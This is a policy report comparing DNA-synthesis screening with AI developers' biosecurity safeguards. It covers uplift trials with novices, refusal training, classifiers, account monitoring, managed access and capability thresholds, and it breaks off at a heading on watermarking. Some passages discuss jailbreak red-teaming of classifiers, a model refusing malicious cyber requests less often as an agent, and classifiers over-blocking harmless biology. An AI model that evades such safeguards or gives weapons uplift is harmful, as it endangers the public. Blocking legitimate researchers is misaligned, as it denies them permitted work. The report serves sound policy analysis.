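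An order is also easier to judge than a conversation because it shows both what someone wants and who wants it, as *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, by the think tank IFP, points out. Leading synthesis providers have followed a common protocol since 2009, so lawmakers know roughly what they would be requiring. AI developers have no standard thresholds for deciding which model abilities call for stronger measures, according to Chan and colleagues. IFP also counts fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. A little more effort there might therefore make a big difference.

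People can also support screening without agreeing about AI. The open letter that FAI helped organise in June 2026 calls for mandatory screening even though it describes the evidence on present threats from AI as "genuinely mixed". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. If AI turned out to add little to the danger, screening would still guard against a risk that governments recognised decades ago, while duties on AI developers would have achieved much less.

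The letter contains no requests for AI developers. One may question why AI executives call for rules on another industry, though the Johns Hopkins center notes that many leading AI companies have put considerable resources into their own safeguards.

AI developers' own safeguards may not be enough. Transformer reports that only 3 percent of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, and predicts that some developers will release language models with none. It uses the 3 percent figure to argue that society must also secure the later stages, above all DNA synthesis, though someone who favours duties for developers could take the same figure as proof that voluntary action has failed.

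These are good reasons to deal with DNA first, but weaker reasons to stop there. In a post published a day after the letter, Wormuth, the president of NTI, wrote that she signed it because she considers mandatory screening practical and effective. She added that screening should not be the only guardrail and that managed access could form part of a layered defence. According to the Belfer Center, physical obstacles such as the need for equipment and trained staff still matter but are weakening.

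If checking orders and customers is the only safeguard, it has to work nearly every time. The case for relying on it alone is therefore strongest if Congress passes a general screening mandate and screeners keep up with AI-designed sequences. While either is in doubt, a second check has some value, even if it is less precise.

### What restrictions could cost the defence

The AI abilities that worry people also help prevent disease, so restricting models has a drawback that DNA screening largely avoids. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects AI to flag unusual disease patterns, speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, and help investigators tell a natural outbreak from a deliberate one. It asks for at least as much attention to these uses as to the threats. Chan and colleagues warn that rules suppressing abilities indiscriminately would give up something that is "itself a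 form of biosecurity". The Hoover Institution (2025) similarly argues that a United States that "rides the brakes" on biotechnology will not lead in it.

Restrictions on AI models already affect legitimate users. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Axios, the company also acknowledged that general users of its most capable model do not have access to protein design and other research biology abilities. An ordinary user with a promising idea for a treatment therefore cannot use those abilities in that model.

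Guerra's answer is tiered access, in which only legitimate scientists can reach the most sensitive biological data. The same approach could apply to models, but it meets the objection only if verification is quick and fair. A small laboratory, or one in a country with few well-known institutions, might struggle to prove that it is legitimate.

The defensive argument also depends on who gains more from open access. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about another RAND study, reports that biology currently favours the attacker, because defenders have to stop every dangerous pathogen and an attacker needs only one to get through. Defenders' one remaining advantage is better access to tools and knowledge, including more money and infrastructure. They would lose that advantage under a blunt restriction that kept the tools from them as well, but keep it under one that reached only attackers.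 The argument from defensive uses is therefore persuasive against broad refusals and bans, but much less so against a narrow duty with a workable route for legitimate users.

### If only some of the premises hold

The premises do not all apply to the same models, and some of them mainly support a duty on someone else.

| Premise | General-purpose models | Biological AI models | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
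| Help comes before or without an order | Applies strongly: explanation, planning, troubleshooting | Applies in part: design comes first, but making the design usually takes an order | Safeguards on models |
| AI designs weaken comparison | Applies mainly when the model runs a biological one | Applies directly | Better screening, perhaps with developers' help |
| Coverage of providers is incomplete | Applies whichever model someone uses | Applies whichever model someone uses | A mandate for providers |
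| A developer can act where a provider cannot | Applies while the developer controls access | Applies while the developer controls access, but refusal rarely works | Safeguards on models |

The case for placing a duty on developers of general-purpose models holds only if the models give substantial early help and the developers can act on it. If the help makes little difference, developers have little to prevent, and a duty to monitor use would achieve nothing if they have no control over the model.

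For biological models, the case for developer duties depends more on AI-designed sequences. Developers can seldom teach these models to refuse, so their duty would instead be to consider who may use a model or to mark what it produces. Most of this case would disappear if screeners learned to recognise AI-designed sequences reliably without developers' help.

If only the complaints about providers are true, Congress should pass a general mandate, pay for better screening and leave AI developers alone.

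Some premises might also become true later. Lee (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, proposes an "if-then" approach that links particular hazardous abilities to particular policy responses. Guerra told Axios in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so a rule of this kind might restrict few tools at first. Someone would still have to start testing tools before they crossed a threshold, to know when they did.

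## How much do AI models help people attempt dangerous biology?

In experiments, general-purpose models from mid-2025 helped beginners a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but much less, if at all, with finishing work in a laboratory. Newer models give better advice, so these results may understate what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026, though it is hard to say by how much.

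### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, in which researchers compare a model's score on hard questions with that of human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model got 43.8 percent right on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in laboratory work. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties got 22.1 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad evidence review for policymakers, found in February that models now match or beat experts on many such tests.

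Knowledge tests do not measure uplift, because nobody acts on the model's answers. Experts write the questions, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. OpenAI warns in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory data. Turner (2026) devotes a preprint, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, to the wide gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

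A better method is to give people computer-based tasks and compare a group that has a model with a group that has only the internet. This shows whether people can get useful help from the model. Early studies mostly asked for written answers or plans, and found little benefit from the models. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage, and a RAND exercise in which models made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. Anthropic reported a larger effect in 2025 for a model without its usual safeguards. But these studies have often been very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

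Laboratory trials make the same comparison with people doing hands-on lab work. They reveal mistakes that a written plan doesn't show, such as clumsy technique or the wrong choice of materials. They are also expensive, and slow enough that the models are often out of date by the time the results appear.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. Even publishing a study of AI assistance with such weapons might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that need similar skills, and readers have to judge how well the results apply to weapons work.

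### The trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind at the time (LLM stands for large language model). Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. From late June to late August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

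The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, and blocked AI tools on their devices. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous exchanges. Everyone first had four hours of training in using a chatbot well.

The trial had five tasks. Three "core" tasks together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

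Very few of the trial's participants succeeded, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
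| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a low-risk virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

On the main measure, the AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. So few participants finished that this difference means very little. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from the AI group being about a quarter as likely to finish as the internet group to being 2.6 times as likely.

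The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, with 80 percent of the AI group succeeding against 63 percent of the other group. This evidence is weaker, though, because dropping people after random assignment can make the two groups less alike. The AI group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of the AI group.

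Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent. Active Site is somewhat confident, based on the upper limit, that the effect was not large. People could reasonably disagree, because at that limit, if 6 in 100 beginners could do a task unaided, about 16 in 100 could do it with AI.

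The trial's team had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. In a companion survey, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial was too small, with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore poor evidence that AI made no difference. The results are still fairly good evidence that the survey respondents were wrong to expect about a quarter of AI-assisted beginners to finish within eight weeks.

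Even these low rates are hard to apply to real projects, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A model might also help with the missing parts, so it is unclear whether leaving them out raises or lowers the estimate of uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

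### Why the models helped so little

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

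One explanation is tacit knowledge, since people may learn laboratory technique better by watching someone's hands than by reading about it. Hong and colleagues also suspect that beginners lacked the background to ask good questions and catch mistakes.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another reason in the transcripts: the models often gave bad advice. Their analysis, a joint project of the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, focused on the DNA assembly task. Participants had to make some choices at the computer before starting bench work, and a model should have been most useful at this stage. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far chose correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

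The participants' notebooks showed that 31 of the 60 made choices in their last attempt that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. That estimate may be too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done. Still, some of what had looked like a lack of manual skill was probably a lack of good advice, which better models can provide.

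### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported much larger effects in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' trial. They gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of in silico (computer-based) biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout. Those with AI could consult several models and compare the answers.

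Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult AI or colleagues.

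These beginners were still wrong more than four times out of five, and they were often confident in their wrong answers. When they reported complete confidence, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the internet group. Someone who acts on a confident wrong answer in a laboratory may lose weeks.

The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did when using them. On one set of questions, the models scored 49 percent without human help, while beginners using them scored 25 percent. These beginners therefore weren't getting the full benefit of existing models, and uplift could grow just from people learning to use them better.

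AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, where beginners scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without. Everyone working on that set had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant they had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the models' value lay in finding and combining public information. The evidence for this is thin, though, because that set was missing part of its instructions and some models refused to answer.

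### How both results can be true

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. Getting the right answer to a question is only part of what a successful experiment requires.

Suppose a project needs both a sound plan and competent bench work, and a model raises the share of beginners who find a sound plan from 20% to 60%. If only one in ten of those people can carry the plan out, the model triples the share who finish, from 2% to 6%. But in a trial with 76 people in each group, that would mean one or two successes without the model and four or five with it, and chance could easily hide the difference.

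So AI models can have a large effect on computer tasks even when no effect is visible in the laboratory. Another problem in the 2025 trial was that many of the plans for the DNA task were bad.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published too early to include the trial, but it mentions a forthcoming study backed by the Frontier Model Forum that was apparently the same one. The report called the evidence on real-world uplift mixed. It said controlled studies and new tests suggested that AI could help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies still had to confirm this. The trial was a larger study, and it did not confirm the greater benefit from AI for finished laboratory work.

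### What the results mean for the models of late 2026

Participants in both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models they examined no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the trial transcripts. The older models also did much worse than the newer ones with badly written prompts, which beginners tend to write. They therefore think that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but it is based on checking the models' advice rather than watching new beginners follow it.

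AI developers' own assessments have moved in the same direction. In 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a level of concern. Anthropic went further in September 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These are a company's judgments about what its own model could do, and they do not measure how many people would succeed.

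Late-2026 models still have weaknesses that would matter to a beginner. *LabBench*, a test by the company Gamow Labs (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), gave models the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The two best models met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, but a beginner, unlike a trained biologist, probably could not supply such a hint.

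For these reasons, the 2025 trial offers little reassurance about current models. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. Active Site intends to repeat the trial as models and users improve. Repeating it with current models would do more to settle the question than another knowledge test.

### How much does inexperience protect us?

Specialists also disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society should not count on inexperience for protection. Other experts, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think that obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices.

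The trial offers evidence for both sides. More than half the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although people had expected that task to depend heavily on mentoring. However, about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks. If beginners can learn such a skill from videos, the danger may be greater than people assumed, but less of it is due to AI models.

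Automation could also lower the barrier by having machines do the bench work. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Turner, in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of its breakdowns. The study does not show that novices could do dangerous work there, and it does not measure uplift.

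The focus on beginners may also miss the people who gain most. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may benefit more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and breadth. A well-resourced group might gain relatively little, but a small improvement could matter more in its case. Neither the trial nor the computer study can test these ideas, since both recruited novices.

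### Biological AI models

Most of the evidence on biological AI models concerns what they can design, and there is much less on uplift. Developers increasingly add chat interfaces to these models, which should make them easier to use, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on the size of this effect. Active Site says its trial method could be extended to biological design tools.

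Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements that are easily confused. Predicting a protein's structure is much easier than designing a protein that works, and designing a whole genome is harder still. Someone then has to build a living organism or a functioning virus from the design. A new sequence may have no function, and even a working organism or virus may be harmless.

The most striking published result is a set of complete virus genomes generated with two models, Evo and Evo 2. Sixteen of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. They infect bacteria, not people, but Chan and colleagues see the work as an important step from designing parts of biological systems to designing whole ones.

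Sequences from Evo 2 often fail to reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes, and the working viruses designed with it closely resemble known ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI designs often fail and need laboratory testing, though producing and testing them is still much faster than designing by hand. This supports the expectation that biological models mainly help trained people, who are fewer than chatbot users but may be able to do more.

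The two reviews differ in emphasis on how near the danger is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some models can already generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. Chan and colleagues put more weight on the lack of a complete demonstration with a human pathogen. Both can be true, because a design has not necessarily been made into a working pathogen. The lack of a demonstration is also limited reassurance, because laws and treaties make it hard for researchers to test harmful designs.

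Policymakers have expert ratings instead of trials. They can use these ratings to decide which tools to look at first, but the ratings don't measure uplift. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of 57 leading biological tools as high-risk. According to Chan and colleagues, that analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it, so developers were apparently not keeping the riskier tools under tighter control.

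General-purpose models may make it harder to rate the risk of biological models. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), expects coding agents to become better at reproducing biological tools from limited published information. If they do, the risk from a biological model that its developer has kept private would depend partly on what general-purpose models can do.

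## What safeguards can a developer put on a model?

An AI developer can add safeguards against misuse at several stages, from choosing the training data to guarding the finished model. Large developers already use most of these safeguards on general-purpose models, and several resemble measures that DNA providers take. Biological AI models have fewer safeguards, and some of those are still prototypes.

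Most published results come from developers. Anthropic has published a good deal about biology, partly because it offers one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply to use Claude Mythos, which has looser ones (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

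A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data, since a model is less likely to give dangerous advice if it never learned the relevant facts. No duty of DNA synthesis providers matches this closely, because a provider checks each product as it ships, while filtering limits what the model can do before it has any customers. The closest parallel is the list of sequences of concern, which also requires someone to decide in advance which material is too hazardous.

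*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested data filtering by training several fairly small language models from scratch, some of them on text stripped of material about biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. But filtering affects only what a model has memorised, so a model that can search the internet may still find the same information and use it.

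Developers can also avoid training a model on particular skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models in detail, thinks this partly explains why Claude Opus 5 was weaker at the most concerning tasks, including those related to biological threats, than its general ability would suggest (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*). If so, Anthropic gave up some of the model's ability in biology to offer its other abilities more freely.

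The main difficulty with filtering training data is that much of the biology that helps with vaccine design also helps with misuse, so a filter strict enough to hinder misuse may also make the model worse at medicine. The developer also has to decide what to filter out before training, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again. Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes acting even earlier, by controlling who can obtain the most sensitive biological datasets.

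### Training the model to refuse

After a model has learned from its data, the developer trains it further, in part to decline dangerous requests. This resembles a DNA synthesis provider's refusal to fill an order, but a provider can first ask for a grant number or a biosafety review, whereas a model usually has only the information in the conversation.

Developers use system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests, to report how well refusal works. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic reported that the model handled extended conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5. It did slightly worse on single harmful requests, mainly ones about illegal substances, and it rarely refused harmless requests.

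More capable models do not necessarily refuse harmful requests more reliably. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent on computer-security tasks, without the extra safeguards the company adds in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those tasks did not involve biology, but the result is a reason not to rely on refusal training alone.

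A deeper limit is that refusals depend on the wording of a request and very little on the user's intent, as Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in *BioFirewall*. A model may therefore refuse a vaccine researcher who writes bluntly and help someone whose purpose is less obvious.

### Classifiers that check requests and answers

A classifier is a smaller, separate AI system that checks users' requests and the main model's responses. It is the closest equivalent to the screening of DNA orders, because it looks for content of concern before the user receives a response. It also gives the developer a second check if the main model fails to refuse.

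Anthropic's classifiers follow a written set of rules about which biology content to allow. When a classifier detects a restricted request to Fable, a less capable model answers instead. A DNA provider would pause the order and ask the customer for evidence, whereas a Fable user immediately gets a weaker answer. A professional who needs more has to apply separately for access to a less restricted model.

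When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. Safeguards for all topics together triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure is low partly because most people were not asking about biology, and biologists would have been blocked much more often.

In August Anthropic rewrote the restrictions to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. People could use Fable more freely to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology. But the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design,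 so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85 percent figure measures how much less often the classifier intervened. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use research could serve good or bad ends). To judge how much protection remained, a reader would need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifier missed, which the figure does not show.

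The evidence is better on deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside teams found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning no single method that would unlock a wide range of blocked requests. *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5* (2026), a news story about the launch, adds that Fable also resisted automated attempts much better than earlier Opus models. These results are encouraging, and the testing is roughly comparable to the adversarial tests that NIST is supposed to run on DNA screeners. But someone might still get a harmful answer to a particular question, and people with more time might find a universal jailbreak.

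Classifiers are also hard to make accurate because harmful and beneficial biology overlap. Scientists making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore blocks a margin of requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, but a wider margin causes more false alarms.

Sending requests to a weaker model is useful only while that model is much weaker at the dangerous tasks, which may not be for long. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page, reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 percent on a protein-design test, above the earlier Mythos 5.1's 79.1 percent. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable, which makes sense if the gap in ability has largely closed.

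### Monitoring accounts

A classifier evaluates the text it is given, but some misuse becomes visible only over many conversations. Developers therefore also look for suspicious patterns in how an account uses a model, and can block the account. This resembles a DNA synthesis provider's duties to keep records and report orders that it cannot clear.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Readers cannot tell from such announcements how many other such users the company missed.

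Another drawback is that if evidence against a user builds up gradually, the model may give useful help before anyone acts. The developer also cannot see what the user does with other companies' models or in a laboratory.

Monitoring requires the developer to keep data that some customers would rather it did not have. Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos for 30 days by default, while the new American policy requires suppliers to keep records of DNA orders for eight years. Thirty days may be enough to notice current misuse but would not help an investigator who started a year later.

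Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for customers who do not want the company to store their conversations. It would automatically monitor prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. The system was not yet available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. For a drug company with valuable unpublished research, it could remove an important objection to monitoring.

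### Managed access for verified researchers

Managed access is the developer's equivalent of the customer screening that DNA synthesis providers do. Researchers can apply to use capabilities that the developer blocks in the public model. Without managed access, strong classifiers would also keep professional biologists from using those capabilities.

In June 2026, Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of people who defend computer systems and infrastructure. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets life-science professionals use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. By November it had expanded the programme, and biomedical organisations could apply through it to use Mythos 5.2.

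For much scientific work, the public model, Fable 5.2, is nearly as good as Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos scored 75.3 percent, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap between the models matters far more to protein designers. Mythos scored 85.1 percent on the protein-design test, and Anthropic had this kind of work in mind when it kept molecular design out of Fable.

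Verifying a user is in one way a weaker check than screening a DNA customer. A DNA provider still has to ask about each flagged sequence when it knows the customer, but a verified Mythos user can ask many questions after a single approval. This is a good reason to keep monitoring verified users, as Anthropic does by default.

Verification also establishes a person's identity and profession more easily than their intentions. The users Anthropic blocked in September were scientists, so professional standing alone is not enough. Verification may still deter some people, since the developer knows the name and employer of any verified user who misuses a model.

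### Protecting the model's parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that make it work. Someone who stole a copy of them could run the model on their own computers, where the developer's classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks would not apply. Much of the value of the other safeguards therefore depends on keeping the parameters secure.

The duty on DNA suppliers closest to protecting a model from theft is the one on manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers. A buyer can use the machine to make DNA without sending anyone an order, so the manufacturer should sell only to customers who restrict it to legitimate users. A stolen model is worse than a stolen synthesizer in one respect, because the thief can copy it.

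Little public evidence exists about how well developers protect their models' parameters. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Anthropic's April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists security controls against theft among the measures Anthropic applied. The others were classifiers, controls on who could be exempt from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and threat intelligence. With these in place, Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological misuse "very low but not negligible".

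Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers the security of model parameters in describing how the company guards against harmful behaviour by its own models. Theft by outsiders and misbehaviour by a model require some of the same protections. A list of controls is weaker evidence than a test by people trying to defeat them, but publishing such a test in full might help a thief.

This safeguard is irrelevant to an open-weight model because the developer has chosen to publish the parameters. Refusal training and data exclusion may still have some effect on such a model, but anyone who runs it can alter it.

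### How developers decide when to apply stronger safeguards

Safeguards cost money and inconvenience legitimate users, so developers try to match them to what a model can do. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. DNA screening has no close equivalent. Providers check each order for sequences of concern, and the result does not depend on what else they sell.

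Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar system. In the April 2025 version, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help with known threats, and Critical capability if, among other things, it could enable experts to develop highly dangerous new threats. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code, as High and activated the corresponding safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

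Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the level for biological and similar weapons covers models that could help people with limited resources cause harm with them. The company also sets alert points below each level to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches it.

All three companies therefore try to recognise when a model starts to help relatively unskilled people, but they do not need proof that it does. OpenAI's decision in 2025 was a precaution, as was Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4 the same year.

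By 2026 Anthropic was treating its best models as having reached CB-1. The harder question was whether they had also reached CB-2.

| Model | Date of judgment | Had it reached CB-2? | How Anthropic qualified or explained the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | No | A "much less clear" judgment than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | "Some uncertainty" |
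| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | No | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same disqualifying weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | No | Very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging what is new or important |

In the June assessment, Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm. The company acted on that danger by putting expanded biology safeguards on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, even though it placed all three below the CB-2 threshold.

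That conclusion would have been harder to reconcile with an earlier definition of CB-2, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had changed the test to whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and called the change a clarification. The new wording is more specific, which should make it easier to test, but it also appears harder for a model to meet. A DNA provider cannot redefine a sequence of concern in this way if a federal agency controls the list.

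#### The November judgment on Mythos 5.2

In an exercise for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants, including teams of experts, 16 hours to produce a research report with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other involved rare-earth elements. Graders scored the reports and estimated how long the work would have taken without the model. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

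The model seems to have saved a lot of time. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

The ideas were much less impressive. No report from this or any earlier exercise had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overstated the originality of small variations on existing work. Those are serious faults in a substitute for a leading specialist, and they support the decision to place the model below CB-2.

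Anthropic's exercise is weaker evidence about uplift because the time saved and the participants' answers are opinions about what would have happened without the model. The trial with 153 beginners measured what happens without the model directly, but unlike the exercise, it did not include experts or the current model.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic decides. The company makes an overall judgment from many measurements without stating what result would have led to the opposite answer. He doubts that this method would give advance warning if a model suddenly overcame its weaknesses. Outsiders could more easily check a specific threshold, such as a feasibility score from independent graders. But such a threshold might be too rigid, since a model could reach the score without being dangerous or be dangerous without reaching it.

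### Safeguards for biological AI models

Most biological models cannot refuse requests the way a chatbot can, so their developers need other safeguards. A few developers already leave hazardous data out of training or limit access to their models. Watermarking and design-stage screening are still prototypes.

#### Data exclusion and managed access

The Arc Institute and its partners excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants when they trained Evo 2, one of the two models behind the working bacteriophages. As intended, the model was poor at predicting such viruses. Excluding data is in one way easier for a biological model than for a chatbot, because biological databases label sequences by organism. But the exclusion also makes the model less useful to researchers working on vaccines or treatments for those viruses, and a user who has the parameters can train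 the model further on the missing data.

Managed access could preserve more of the benefit. NTI has proposed a system in which the strictness of checks depends on the tool's risk and whether the user has shown a legitimate purpose. Ali and colleagues report that NTI regards this as the foundation for other safeguards on biological tools, but they describe the proposals as pilots still to be explored. Anthropic's verification programme shows that a company can run such a system for a general-purpose model that also designs proteins, but a university group that publishes a specialised tool may have no staff to check applicants.

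#### Marking designs with SynthID Bio

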